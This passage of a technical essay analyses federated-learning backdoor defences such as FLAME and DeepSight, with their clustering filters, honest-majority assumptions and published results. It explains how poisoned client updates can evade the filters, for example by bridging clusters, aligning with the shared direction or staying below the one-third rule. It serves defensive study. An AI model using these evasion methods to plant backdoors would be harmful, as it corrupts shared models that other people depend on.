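Two clients with similar training data should change the global model's predictions in similar ways, and so should have similar DDifs.

### From five clusterings to one

DeepSight runs HDBSCAN separately on the clients' NEUPs, on three sets of DDifs made from different random inputs, and on cosine distances. It computes the cosine distances only from the changes to the output-layer biases, which are ten numbers per client in a ten-class model, whereas FLAME compares all 2.7 million parameters of its CIFAR-10 model.

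For each of these clusterings, two clients are at distance 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they aren't. DeepSight combines the results as

$$d = \frac{1}{3}\left(d_{\cos} + d_{\text{NEUP}} + \frac{d_1 + d_2 + d_3}{3}\right)$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ come from the three sets of DDifs. Two clients that share a cluster in every run except one of the DDif runs are at a distance of 1/9. If only the NEUPs put them together, the distance is 2/3. A final run of HDBSCAN on these combined distances gives the clusters that the filter uses.

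Rieger and colleagues don't require any cluster to contain a majority of the models, and they prefer too many clusters to one that mixes benign and backdoored models. The number of clusters also no longer determines which models are accepted. DeepSight uses the flags from the threshold exceedings to accept a whole cluster if fewer than a third of its members are suspicious, and rejects the whole cluster otherwise. They set the limit at a third instead of a half because a backdoored model is more likely to go unflagged than a benign one is to be flagged.

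DeepSight doesn't specify how its combination of clusterings treats HDBSCAN's outliers. This matters because an honest client with unique data is likely to be an outlier, and DeepSight is meant to keep such clients.

### Keeping more than one honest group

The advantage over a single majority cluster is easiest to see with users who write about different subjects. Suppose that a round has 100 clients in three well-separated groups:

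| Group | Clients | Flagged | Suspicious share | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football writers | 60 | 3 | 5% | Accepts |
| Tax writers | 15 | 2 | 13% | Accepts |
| Attackers | 25 | 22 | 88% | Rejects |

DeepSight admits all 75 honest clients, including the five it flagged by mistake. It also rejects the three attackers it failed to flag. FLAME's filter admits at most the 60 football writers, so the model learns nothing from the tax writers, however many rounds they take part in.

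FLAME does worse with 40 football writers, 35 tax writers and 25 attackers, because no group has the 51 members it requires and a majority forms only when two groups merge. If the attackers are closer to the football writers than the tax writers are, the first majority consists of 40 honest clients and 25 attackers. DeepSight still evaluates each of the three groups separately.

DeepSight still requires an honest majority. It flags clients by comparing them with the median, so if most clients in a round are malicious, they can control the median and therefore which clients are flagged.

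The one-third rule also lets a single client change the outcome for a whole cluster. If 29 flagged attackers joined a cluster of 60 honest clients, they would make up 32.6% of it and DeepSight would admit the whole cluster. With one more attacker, the share would reach a third and DeepSight would reject all 60 honest clients too. Attackers would find it hard to join an honest cluster, since the NEUPs that cause them to be flagged also help to keep them in a separate one.

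Rieger and colleagues tested a related attack with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. These poisoned between 5% and 20% of their data so that their models would form a bridge between the honest cluster and the backdoored one. DeepSight accepted 19 of the malicious clients and rejected no honest ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe a very similar test of FLAME, with the same client numbers and poisoning range. FLAME's filter alone had a precision of 0%, so every client it rejected was honest. Backdoor accuracy was 0% for both complete defences.

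### What clipping adds to DeepSight

After filtering, DeepSight clips updates to the round's median update length, as FLAME does, but it adds no noise. In the last round of training, the server instead averages each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends each client the model for its own cluster. If attackers got past the filter but formed their own cluster, only they would receive their backdoored model.

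Rieger and colleagues measured how much filtering and clipping each contribute, using nine types of household device. The attackers tried to hide between 1 and 13 phases of a Mirai infection at once. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy:

| Phases hidden | No defence | Clipping only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
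| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

Filtering works on simple backdoors but almost completely fails on complicated ones, because training data with many kinds of malicious traffic no longer looks narrow. Clipping works better on complicated backdoors than on simple ones. These results are some of the best evidence for the adversary's dilemma, because making the backdoor harder to detect also weakened it, even when no defence was used.

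On the main word-prediction and device-traffic tests, DeepSight rejected every attacker and no honest clients, and main-task accuracy was the same as without an attack. Backdoor accuracy was 0% for all 24 types of device, although for three of them the attack had also failed without a defence. Main-task accuracy averaged 96.5% across the devices, but it fell from 100% to 87.5% for a Google Home speaker and to 83.7% for a LiFx light bulb. The filter rejected no honest clients in either case, so something else, perhaps the clipping, must have caused the drops.

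### Where DeepSight's filter fails

The filter misses attackers who poison little of their data. It missed 6 of 25 malicious clients when the poisoned share was 8% or 10% and all 25 when the share was 5%, but the backdoor still failed each time.

The filter also seems to have rejected no clients on CIFAR-10. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the reported negative predictive value is 80% and there is no figure for precision, as expected when a filter admits everyone. Backdoor accuracy still fell from 100% to 0%, so clipping must have removed the backdoor. On MNIST, however, the filter rejected exactly the malicious clients.

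DeepSight treats narrow data as a sign of attack, so honest clients whose data is naturally narrow pose a different problem. When Rieger and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 client images from a single class, the filter flagged no honest clients but also detected no attackers. When everyone's data is narrow, the median count is low and no client stands out. A harder case would be a few honest clients with narrow data among many with broad data. If the few formed their own cluster, DeepSight might flag most of them and therefore reject the cluster.

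An attacker could also leave the output layer unchanged, since the NEUPs and the threshold exceedings depend on it. Rieger and colleagues tried this on the device traffic with 90% poisoned data and up to 100,000 passes over the data, and the malicious models never learned the backdoor. This may not hold for larger networks, which have more layers in which to learn it.

Combining several clusterings is meant to protect against attacks on any one of them. In one test, attackers who trained their models to have ordinary DDifs evaded the DDif clustering but were still caught by the other measures. On the word-prediction data, the DDif clustering alone missed every attacker, even though they had not disguised their DDifs. The honest models differed from one another so much more than the malicious ones did that the clustering grouped the attackers as the majority and labelled everyone else as outliers.

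But in the same comparison, clustering by NEUPs alone rejected 100% of the attackers in all 20 settings, as the full combination did, so DeepSight may not need all of its parts. The combination may still reject fewer honest clients, but the comparison doesn't include how many each version rejected.

### Later filters

The filters of 2025 and 2026 mostly change what the server compares. CLIP-Fed, by Gai and colleagues, still clusters with HDBSCAN, but on compressed models. Compression should make attackers easier to separate from honest clients if the two groups differ mainly along the few directions it keeps. It could also discard a small backdoor component.

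Because attackers can imitate the angles and lengths of honest updates, MARS, by Wan and colleagues, departs further from FLAME and compares scores for how strongly neurons might respond to a trigger. Like DeepSight's threshold exceedings, these scores are meant to be evidence of an attack in themselves. A filter that uses them could reject a group of updates for its high scores, whereas FLAME can reject a group only for being outside the majority. The filter's accuracy would then depend on how well the scores reflect a real trigger, which the server never sees.

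FedGraph, by Chen and colleagues, keeps FLAME's majority rule and changes only the input to HDBSCAN, replacing cosine distances with the graph features described earlier. In the language-model tests it rejected nearly all the malicious clients and few honest ones, whereas FLAME did the opposite under one of the attacks. A majority rule can evidently work well on this task if the features separate malicious clients from honest ones.

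The number of honest clients also suited the rule, which stops clustering once one cluster contains a majority of clients. With six honest clients out of ten, the filter keeps all six and excludes every attacker if the honest clients cluster first. With only one or two attackers, it could stop at six and leave out two or three honest clients.

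## Do honest clients form the largest dense cluster?

Nguyen and colleagues say that FLAME makes no specific assumptions about the attack or about how the clients' data is distributed. But its filter treats the first cluster to reach a majority as honest, and that is correct only under three conditions:

1. Honest clients are a majority in every round.
2. Honest clients' updates are closer to one another than to the attackers' updates.
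3. Updates that could plant a backdoor lie away from the honest ones.

Each condition can fail. Small rounds sometimes lack an honest majority by chance. Even when most clients are honest, the filter can admit a group made up mostly of attackers, as it did in one of the FLAME paper's tests. The complete defence still removed the backdoor in that test, so the protection must have come from clipping and noise.

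### Are honest clients a majority in every round?

Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% in image classification, intrusion detection and word prediction. They report that below 50%, the filter admitted only honest models and backdoor accuracy (BA) was 0%. At 50% it admitted every model, and above 50% most of the models it admitted were malicious. In image classification, the filter still rejected some malicious models above 50% because they weren't similar enough to the others to join the cluster.

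The result below 50% is hard to reconcile with the main CIFAR-10 test, where about one in seven admitted models was malicious at a malicious share of only 20%. The two tests may have divided the images differently. The paper calls its CIFAR-10 data highly IID in one passage, but non-IID when it discusses varying the malicious share.

In another test, clients joined and dropped out at random. Of the 100 clients, 25 were malicious, and between 60 and 90 took part in each round. BA was 0% in every round. Even if all 25 attackers had taken part in a round with 60 clients, they would have made up only 42% of it. The test therefore shows that FLAME copes with a changing malicious share while honest clients are the majority.

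An honest majority in the population doesn't ensure one in every round, as the earlier example with 30% malicious clients showed. If the server draws $n$ clients at random from a very large population with that share, the chance that at least half of them are malicious is

$$\sum_{j \ge n/2} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.3^{\,j}\, 0.7^{\,n-j}$$

| Clients drawn | Chance in one round | Chance of at least one such round in 1,000 |
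|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 0.24% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 2% |

With ten clients, the chance of six or more attackers is 4.7%. Six attackers can form the majority cluster without any honest clients, and the filter then rejects everyone else. They also control the median update length, so clipping no longer limits them reliably. FLAME doesn't use information from earlier rounds, so previous rounds with an honest majority don't protect the model when attackers are in the majority.

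Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients are enough. Let $q$ be the malicious share of the population and $\alpha$ the largest share that the server can tolerate in a round, where $q < \alpha < 1/2$. The share stays within $\alpha$ in all of $T$ rounds, with probability at least $p$, if

$$n \ge \frac{1}{D(\alpha, q)}\ln\frac{T}{1-p}, \qquad D(\alpha,q) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

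$D$ measures how far apart the two shares are. If the population is smaller than the required $n$, the server can include everyone.

For a 99% chance of an honest majority in every one of 1,000 rounds, the formula gives about 25 clients per round if 10% of the population is malicious, 140 if 30% is, and 575 if 40% is. These sample sizes are sufficient but may be larger than necessary, and they don't depend on which filter the server uses.

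An operator interested only in accuracy would have little reason to draw so many clients per round. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, found that the benefit of adding clients usually levelled off between 10 and 50 per round, even on a dataset with more than 340,000 training clients. Very large rounds could also make training unstable. On a handwriting task, the share of runs in which training accuracy at least halved in a single round rose from 0% with 10 clients to 80% with 800. Clipping the updates prevented these failures, so FLAME's clipping might too.

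The calculation also assumes that the server draws clients at random. Charles and colleagues point out that in systems with many devices, availability often determines who takes part. Suppose that 5% of clients are malicious and always available, while each honest client is available a tenth of the time. Attackers would then make up about 34% of the available clients, and a round of ten clients would often lack an honest majority.

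### Are honest clients closest to one another?

Since honest clients all train on the same task, one might expect them to be one another's nearest neighbours. The simple model of honest updates introduced earlier gives a reason to doubt this. There, each update combines a shared part, here called $c$ and given length 1, with the client's own part of length $r$, and the cosine between two honest updates is $1/(1+r^2)$. An honest update has a larger cosine with the shared direction:

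$$\cos(u_i, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

Two honest updates differ by both clients' own parts, but an honest update differs from the shared direction only by its own part. An update along $c$ is therefore closer to every honest client than any two honest clients are to each other:

| $r$ | Distance between honest clients | Distance from an honest client to $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
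| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Honest updates can be this spread out in practice. Charles and colleagues found that after a few rounds of federated averaging, clients' updates were nearly at right angles to one another, with an average cosine close to zero.

Suppose a round has 60 honest clients with values of $r$ close to 2, and 40 attackers whose updates all point along $c$. Because FLAME's settings select single linkage, the attackers join one another first, at a distance of almost zero. Honest clients then join them one at a time, at distances of around 0.55, starting with those whose own parts are smallest. If the software stops at the first majority, the cluster has 51 members, made up of 40 attackers and 11 honest clients. The filter rejects the other 49 honest clients.

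Updates that point exactly along $c$ would be harmless, since $c$ is what honest clients agree on. To plant a backdoor, the attackers have to add something. Suppose they all add the same component of length $b$, at right angles to the honest updates. The distance between an attacker and an honest client is then

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+b^2)(1+r^2)}}$$

This is smaller than the distance between two honest clients whenever $b < r$. For example, with $r = 2$ and $b = 1$, it is 0.68, compared with 0.80 between honest clients.

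The filter does limit the attackers in this model. If $b$ is greater than $r$, the honest clients join one another first and the filter admits only them. But the limit loosens as honest clients become more varied. To pass the filter, the attackers' component must be less than half as long as the shared part when $r = 0.5$, but it can be almost three times as long when $r = 3$.

When the server averages the admitted updates, the honest clients' own parts mostly cancel because they point in different directions, but the attackers' component doesn't. With $r = 2$ and $b = 1$, the attackers' component would be 0.40 times as long as the shared part in a plain average of all 100 clients and 0.78 times as long after filtering, so the filter would almost double the attackers' effect. Clipping wouldn't reduce this effect, because the attackers' updates are shorter than a typical honest update (1.4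 compared with about 2.2).

This model leaves out important features of real training. Honest clients with similar data have more in common than $c$, so they are closer together. The length of the attackers' component also doesn't determine how well the backdoor works. Still, the model predicts the kind of result seen in the FedGraph test described earlier, where attackers outnumbered honest clients in the admitted group.

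### FLAME's test with uneven data

Nguyen and colleagues tested how differences between clients' data affect FLAME by assigning each client to one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Each client received a fixed share of its images from its own class and the rest at random. A share of 0% makes the data IID, and at 100% each client has images from only one class. The attackers used constrain-and-scale.

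The filter admitted no malicious models when the data was fairly even, but failed to detect them when it was very uneven. This is expected from the geometry, since uneven data makes each client's own part longer. BA still stayed at 0% throughout, and main-task accuracy (MA) fell slightly, from 91.9% at a share of 60% to 91.0% at 100%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested projected gradient descent with a backdoor on rare inputs. FLAME again stopped the attack at every degree of unevenness they tried, and MA stayed about the same as without a defence.

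These are good results for the complete defence, but they come from a single round in which the global model had almost finished learning. Nguyen and colleagues say this is why MA didn't fall much even though the filter performed worse. The test doesn't show how well a model would learn from scratch if the filter kept rejecting honest clients. At a share of 100%, with ten clients per class, a cluster of 51 could include clients from as few as six of the ten classes.

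Their explanation for the small fall in MA is also doubtful. They write that FLAME sets a higher noise level because the filter hasn't detected all the malicious models. But FLAME calculates the noise from the median length of all the updates in the round, including rejected ones, so failing to detect an attacker doesn't change it. Extra noise is more likely to arise because uneven data makes the updates longer.

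### Do dangerous updates lie apart?

The filter could afford to miss attackers if the updates it missed were harmless. That is what the adversary's dilemma predicts.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a test on traffic from household devices with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. If all the attackers poison the same share of their data, their models can form a group with a clear gap between it and the honest models. Here, each attacker instead poisoned a random share between 5% and 20%, which spread the malicious models out and closed the gap. Nguyen and colleagues call this model alignment.

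| | Filtering alone | Complete FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Main-task accuracy | 91.98% | 100% |
| Honest clients rejected | 80 of 120 | 83 of 120 |
| Malicious clients rejected | 0 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Malicious share of admitted models | 66.7% | 67.0% |

The paper gives percentages instead of counts, and its two negative predictive values appear to be swapped. It reports a precision of 0% and a negative predictive value of 33.04% for filtering alone, and 5.68% and 33.33% for complete FLAME. No whole numbers of clients fit the first pair, but both pairs fit exactly if the negative predictive values are swapped. These values differ by only 0.29 percentage points, so about two thirds of the admitted models were malicious either way.

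Attackers made up 40% of the clients in the round, but the filter rejected about two thirds of the honest clients and almost none of the attackers, so most of the models it accepted were malicious. Averaging all 200 models without the filter would have given the attackers less weight. DeepSight, which can accept several clusters, rejected no honest clients in the very similar test described earlier.

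Nguyen and colleagues reply that malicious updates close to honest ones have less impact, and that noise then removes what remains. The first claim doesn't fit their own results. With filtering alone, the aligned updates produced a BA of 100%, so being close to honest updates had not made them harmless. They may have been less harmful than other malicious updates, but after filtering they also made up two thirds of the average.

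Clipping and noise together stopped the attack, but it is unclear which contributed more. The rise in MA from 91.98% to 100% suggests that clipping mattered, perhaps because some of the admitted updates were very long, since noise normally lowers accuracy. But clipping alone can't remove the attackers' majority. If all the admitted updates had the same length after clipping, and the malicious ones all pointed the same way, the attackers could still move the average by two thirds of the clipping bound. At the noise factor FLAME uses for this task, that is 67 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, so the noise can't simply have cancelled their change.

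In an extended version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues respond to researchers who claim to have bypassed FLAME. They argue that a fair test has to include clipping and noise, and that neither of the two attacks they examine accounts for the noise. This is a reasonable defence of FLAME as a whole, and the model-alignment test supports it, but it doesn't show that honest clients form the majority cluster.

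Nguyen and colleagues say that 3DFed, one of the attacks, addresses only clipping and ignores clustering, which is hard to reconcile with the cosines that Wan and colleagues measured. Nguyen and colleagues also think an attacker is very unlikely to find a training setting that keeps updates below a clipping bound that changes every round. But they assume elsewhere that an attacker can train an honest model for comparison, which would give at least a rough idea of normal update lengths. They have stronger evidence from rerunning 3DFed with its designers' code, and report that complete FLAME stopped the attack.

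Later papers cast more doubt on separating attackers by position. *Defending the Edge* (2025) argues that clustering works only if malicious and honest updates occupy different regions, but that a backdoor can work reliably from inside the honest region. Wan and colleagues describe attacks, including CerP, that give malicious updates ordinary lengths and keep them from resembling one another too closely. These attackers wouldn't form the tight group in the example with 40 attackers, but they could be scattered among the honest clients.

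Gai and colleagues assume, as FLAME does, that most clients are honest, and they require a cluster to contain at least half the clients. They acknowledge that some malicious models may remain in that cluster, so their defence tries to remove backdoors from the global model after averaging. FLAME also relies on later steps to deal with attackers that clustering misses.

### What an honest majority guarantees

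If fewer than half the clients in a round are malicious, attackers can't fill a majority cluster by themselves. With $k$ attackers among $n$ clients, the smallest possible cluster has about $n/2 + 1$ members, so the malicious share of the admitted models is at most

$$\frac{k}{n/2+1} \approx \frac{2k}{n}$$

At worst, then, the filter roughly doubles the attackers' share. For a round with 100 clients, the limits are:

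| Malicious clients | Highest possible malicious share after filtering |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 39% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 30 | 59% |
| 40 | 78% |
| 49 | 96% |

An honest majority among the admitted models is therefore guaranteed only if attackers make up no more than about a quarter of the round. FLAME's stated limit of one half is enough to keep the median update length within the honest range, but not to ensure that the average comes mostly from honest clients. Test results were close to the worst case. In the model-alignment test, attackers could have made up at most 79% of the admitted models and actually made up 67%. In the FedGraph test, the maximum was 67% and the actual share was about 61%.

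The filter is certain to admit only honest clients if, at some distance threshold, links between honest clients connect more than half of the round's clients and every attacker is further than that threshold from every honest client. Any majority cluster that forms at or below that threshold must be entirely honest, because the attackers are too few to form one. This condition is stricter than an honest majority, and the server can't check it without knowing which clients are honest.

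Other aggregation rules have a more useful guarantee. Allouah and colleagues call a rule robust if its output $A$ satisfies

$$\|A - \bar{u}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|u_i - \bar{u}_S\|^2$$

for a fixed number $\kappa$ and every set $S$ of clients as large as the honest group, where $\bar{u}_S$ is the average update in the set. In other words, attackers can move the result away from the honest average only in proportion to how much honest clients differ from one another. FLAME as a whole can't meet this definition, since it adds noise even when all the updates are identical.

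Meeting the definition doesn't solve the problem of varied data either. In Allouah and colleagues' analysis, some error remains however long training continues, and it grows with the share of malicious clients and the differences between honest ones. Their definition also concerns distances between parameters, so it doesn't directly limit how well a backdoor works.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnCAgg* that honest updates can be scattered while coordinated malicious ones form a dense cluster. Their defence therefore relies on a few clients, at least two, that are known in advance to be honest. The server uses the distances between these clients to decide how close updates must be to belong together, then looks for the cluster that contains these clients or lies nearest to them. It also rejects cluster members that are too far from every known honest client, which limits the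 chaining that affects single linkage.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' method kept accuracy at 81.0% with 10% malicious clients and 80.7% with 60%, under an attack that makes small changes to honest-looking updates. With 60% malicious clients, no other defence tested exceeded 21%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test FLAME, which they wrongly describe as dividing clients into random groups. Their attacks aimed to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor. The malicious clients also behaved honestly at random, so at most 60% of clients attacked in any round, and many rounds may still have had an honest majority.

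## Measured protection and loss of accuracy

In the tests published with FLAME in 2022, the complete defence cut backdoor accuracy (BA) to 4% or less against every backdoor attack in the main comparison, usually with little loss of main-task accuracy (MA). Later tests by other researchers are much less favourable. In several of them, the filter rejected mostly honest clients, and the backdoor worked about as well as with no defence, or better. Differences in data and round size explain some of this gap, and the use of FLAME versions without clipping and noise may explain some of it too.

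### FLAME's results by attack

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on three tasks. For word prediction, each client was a Reddit user with between 150 and 500 posts, from a pool of about 80,000. For image classification, 100 clients shared the CIFAR-10 images, and 20 of them were malicious. For intrusion detection, they divided traffic from household devices among 20 to 200 clients, each with three hours of recordings. They took each attack's settings from the paper that introduced it.

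Two of the attacks are new here. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits a trigger among several clients, so that no single client trains on all of it. The edge-case attack uses rare inputs that honest clients seldom have in their data. The BA and MA columns give the value without a defence, then with FLAME:

| Attack | Data | BA | MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% → 0% | 22.6% → 22.3% |
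| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% → 0% | 89.8% → 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100% → 0% | 100% → 99.8% |
| DBA | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% → 3.2% | 57.4% → 76.2% |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% → 4.0% | 84.3% → 79.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% → 0.5% | 68.8% → 65.1% |

The protection is strong in every row. Nguyen and colleagues also tested different backdoors, using five trigger sentences for word prediction, 90 pairs of image classes, and 13 kinds of malicious traffic across 24 device types. They report that FLAME stopped all of them.

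MA fell by less than 0.4% only in the three constrain-and-scale tests, although the FLAME paper claims this for all experiments. It fell by 5.0 points under the edge-case attack and by 3.7 under projected gradient descent. Under DBA it rose by 18.8 points, presumably because the attack had damaged the model and FLAME prevented some of that damage.

These changes in MA combine the accuracy lost to the defence with the accuracy regained by stopping the attack. Separating the two requires the accuracy of an unattacked model, which the paper gives only for the constrain-and-scale tests. The loss in those tests is small, at 0.4 points on Reddit, 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on device traffic. For DBA, an MA of 76.2% is much better than 57.4%, but it could still be well below what the same clients would have achieved without an attack.

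FLAME also protected against an attack meant only to degrade the model, not to plant a backdoor. Without a defence, this attack cut MA on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 46.72%, but with FLAME, MA fell only to 91.31%.

### FLAME against other defences

Nguyen and colleagues then compared FLAME with six earlier defences under the constrain-and-scale attack. Krum keeps only the model closest to its neighbours. Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) is another filter, and the median rule takes the median of each parameter across clients. The differential-privacy (DP) defence clips updates and adds noise without filtering. Each cell gives BA followed by MA:

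| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without an attack | – / 22.7% | – / 92.2% | – / 100% |
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 52.3% | 100% / 99.2% |
| Auror | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 26.1% | 100% / 96.6% |
| AFA | 100% / 22.4% | 0% / 91.7% | 100% / 87.4% |
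| DP | 14.0% / 18.9% | 0% / 78.9% | 14.8% / 82.3% |
| Median | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

FLAME's advantage in this comparison is that it worked on all three datasets, which matters to an operator who can't see the clients' data and so can't choose a specialised defence. FoolsGold did slightly better than FLAME on Reddit, and AFA nearly matched it on CIFAR-10, but each failed completely on the other two datasets. The median rule was the only other defence to stop the backdoor on all three, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 42 points.

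### How many honest clients the filter rejected

Accuracy falls only slightly even though the filter rejects many clients. On Reddit, it admitted no attackers, but about seven in nine of the models it rejected came from honest clients.

The paper gives only percentages, but one can work out the counts from them. Krum keeps a single model, so in a round of 100 it rejects 99. Its precision on Reddit was 9.1%, or 9 out of 99, and the one model it kept was malicious, so the round had ten attackers. FLAME rejected all ten with a precision of 22.2%, so it rejected 45 models in total. The same method gives 25 attackers for the device traffic.

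| Data | Precision | Negative predictive value | Models rejected | Honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% | 45 of 100 | 35 of 90 (39%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% | 42 of 100 | 32 of 82 (39%) |
| Device traffic | 59.5% | 100% | 42 of 100 | 17 of 75 (23%) |

The CIFAR-10 counts are the closest fit, but they imply 18 attackers, while the paper describes an experiment with 20. The figures for the rival filters fit even less well. Auror rejected no attackers on CIFAR-10, and 90% of the models it admitted were honest. That is possible only if at most 10% of the clients were malicious, whereas FLAME's two percentages imply a share between 13.8% and 23.8%. Unless these are averages over very different rounds, FLAME and Auror faced different numbers of attackers in what the paper presents as one comparison. FLAME would have had the harder test, so the difference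 doesn't favour FLAME, but it makes the comparison of filters on CIFAR-10 less reliable.

On Reddit, FoolsGold rejected all ten attackers and none of the 90 honest clients. Its MA was 22.5%, compared with 22.3% for FLAME, which rejected 35 honest clients per round and also applied clipping and noise. Together, these steps therefore lowered average accuracy by about 0.2 points.

### What this means for clients with unusual data

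An average may not show which clients are affected most. The filter rejects updates that point away from the majority, so some people, like the tax writers in the earlier example, could have their updates rejected in every round. If the filter rejected honest clients at random instead, each would still contribute to about 61% of the rounds it took part in, and the model would only learn from less data per round.

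Suppose that a tenth of the test inputs come from such people, and that the model's accuracy on those inputs drops by 3 points because it never learns from them. If accuracy for everyone else stays the same, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points, which equals the drop in MA from the undefended Reddit model to FLAME's. The published results are therefore equally consistent with a 0.3-point loss for everyone and a 3-point loss confined to a tenth of users.

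Telling these apart requires knowing which honest clients the filter rejected and how well the final model worked for them. Nguyen and colleagues report neither. FLAME also keeps no record between rounds, so it can't detect that it has rejected the same client many times. With 80,000 users and 100 per round, a user takes part once every 800 rounds on average, so a single rejection could discard that user's only contribution for hundreds of rounds.

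Rejecting unusual clients might be acceptable for a keyboard that suggests words, but it would be more worrying in a federation of hospitals, where an unusual client may be the only hospital that treats a particular group of patients.

### How much longer training takes

Rejecting honest updates could also slow training down. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on traffic from six types of device, with only honest clients and a model that started from random parameters. Across the device types, FLAME needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most 4, to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved without it.

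The relative slowdown is unclear because the paper doesn't give the total number of rounds. An extra 1.67 rounds would be about 8% of a 20-round run but less than 1% of a 200-round run. Device traffic was also the easiest of the three datasets for the filter, which rejected 23% of honest clients there and 39% on Reddit. The test shows that a model can still learn this task under FLAME, but it is weak evidence of how long a word-prediction model with very varied users would take.

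### Three later tests and their set-ups

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a common test bench for attacks and defences and tests FLAME on it, but doesn't propose a defence of its own. The papers on the two newer filters described earlier, MARS (Wan and colleagues) and FedGraph (Chen and colleagues), use FLAME as a baseline.

All three used a Dirichlet distribution to divide the classes randomly and unevenly among clients. A lower value of its parameter $\alpha$ makes the data more uneven.

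| | Dao and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Images (CIFAR-10), handwriting (FEMNIST) | Images (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100) | Fine-tuning language models |
| Clients per round | 10 of 100, 30 of 3,550 | 20 of 100 | All 10 |
| Malicious share | 10% of all clients, drawn at random | 4 of 20 in every round | Up to 40% |
| Data split | $\alpha = 0.5$, by writer for FEMNIST | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ |

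None of the three groups makes clear whether it ran the complete FLAME defence. Dao and colleagues classify FLAME as a filter and don't say whether their version also clips updates and adds noise. Wan and colleagues describe all three steps but don't confirm that they used them all. Chen and colleagues list FLAME among the defences they tested but don't describe its steps. Their results are therefore better evidence about FLAME's clustering than about how well the complete defence protects against backdoors.

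### Results on a common test bench

Dao and colleagues first trained the CIFAR-10 model without attackers until its accuracy levelled off at about 74%. They then switched on the defence and continued honest training for a time. For the next 300 rounds, any attacker the server picked poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples.

Of the attacks below, the first uses a fixed trigger, the second splits a trigger among clients, and the third uses rare inputs. The other two, A3FL and IBA, adjust the trigger to exploit features that the model has already learned. BA is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

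| Attack | BA without defence | BA with FLAME | Attackers rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 84.2% | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| Distributed trigger | 37.8% | 49.6% | 35.6% | 11.7% |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 58.0% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 99.6% | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% | 11.1% | 4.1% |

FLAME's filter did worse here than chance. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the clients were malicious on average, so random rejection would have had about 15% precision. The published figures imply that the filter rejected roughly four of the ten clients per round. Random rejection at that rate would have caught about 40% of the attackers, but the filter caught only 11.5% under the fixed trigger.

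Honest clients were therefore about four times as likely as attackers to be excluded from the average, and the attackers' share of the average rose from about 15% to 22%. The earlier geometric model predicts this outcome when honest data is uneven and attackers stay close to the direction all clients share. The model may also explain why BA was higher with FLAME than without it.

Another possible reason is the server's learning rate, which sets how much of the average update the server applies. Dao and colleagues used 0.1 for every defence that has such a setting, and found that a lower rate slows an attack. If plain averaging used 0.1 and FLAME applied the whole update, the comparison would make FLAME look worse than it is. Several other defences, including FoolsGold at 86.5%, also had a higher BA than plain averaging under the fixed trigger, which would fit this explanation. The learning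 rate would not explain the precision and the share of attackers rejected as easily.

The IBA result is not a fair test of any filter. Dao and colleagues found that the attack's trigger could fool the model on up to 60% of test inputs before the attackers had poisoned anything. The attack partly exploits weaknesses that even an honestly trained model has, and a filter cannot remove those by choosing which clients to exclude.

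On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, the filter was better at finding some attackers. It rejected 69.4% of attackers under the fixed trigger and 79.4% under the distributed one, but only 7.0% under the edge-case attack and 1.3% under IBA. In rounds with no attackers, it rejected 39.3% of the clients, or about 12 of the 30.

That false-alarm rate is almost the same as the 39% of honest Reddit users that FLAME's filter rejected in 2022. These users' data differed naturally, and FLAME's final model reached 72.6% accuracy, about two points below the 74.8% for plain averaging. DeepSight, which can keep several honest groups, rejected 25.6% of clients in such rounds and reached 73.7%, about one point below plain averaging.

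### Why the filter always rejected nine of twenty

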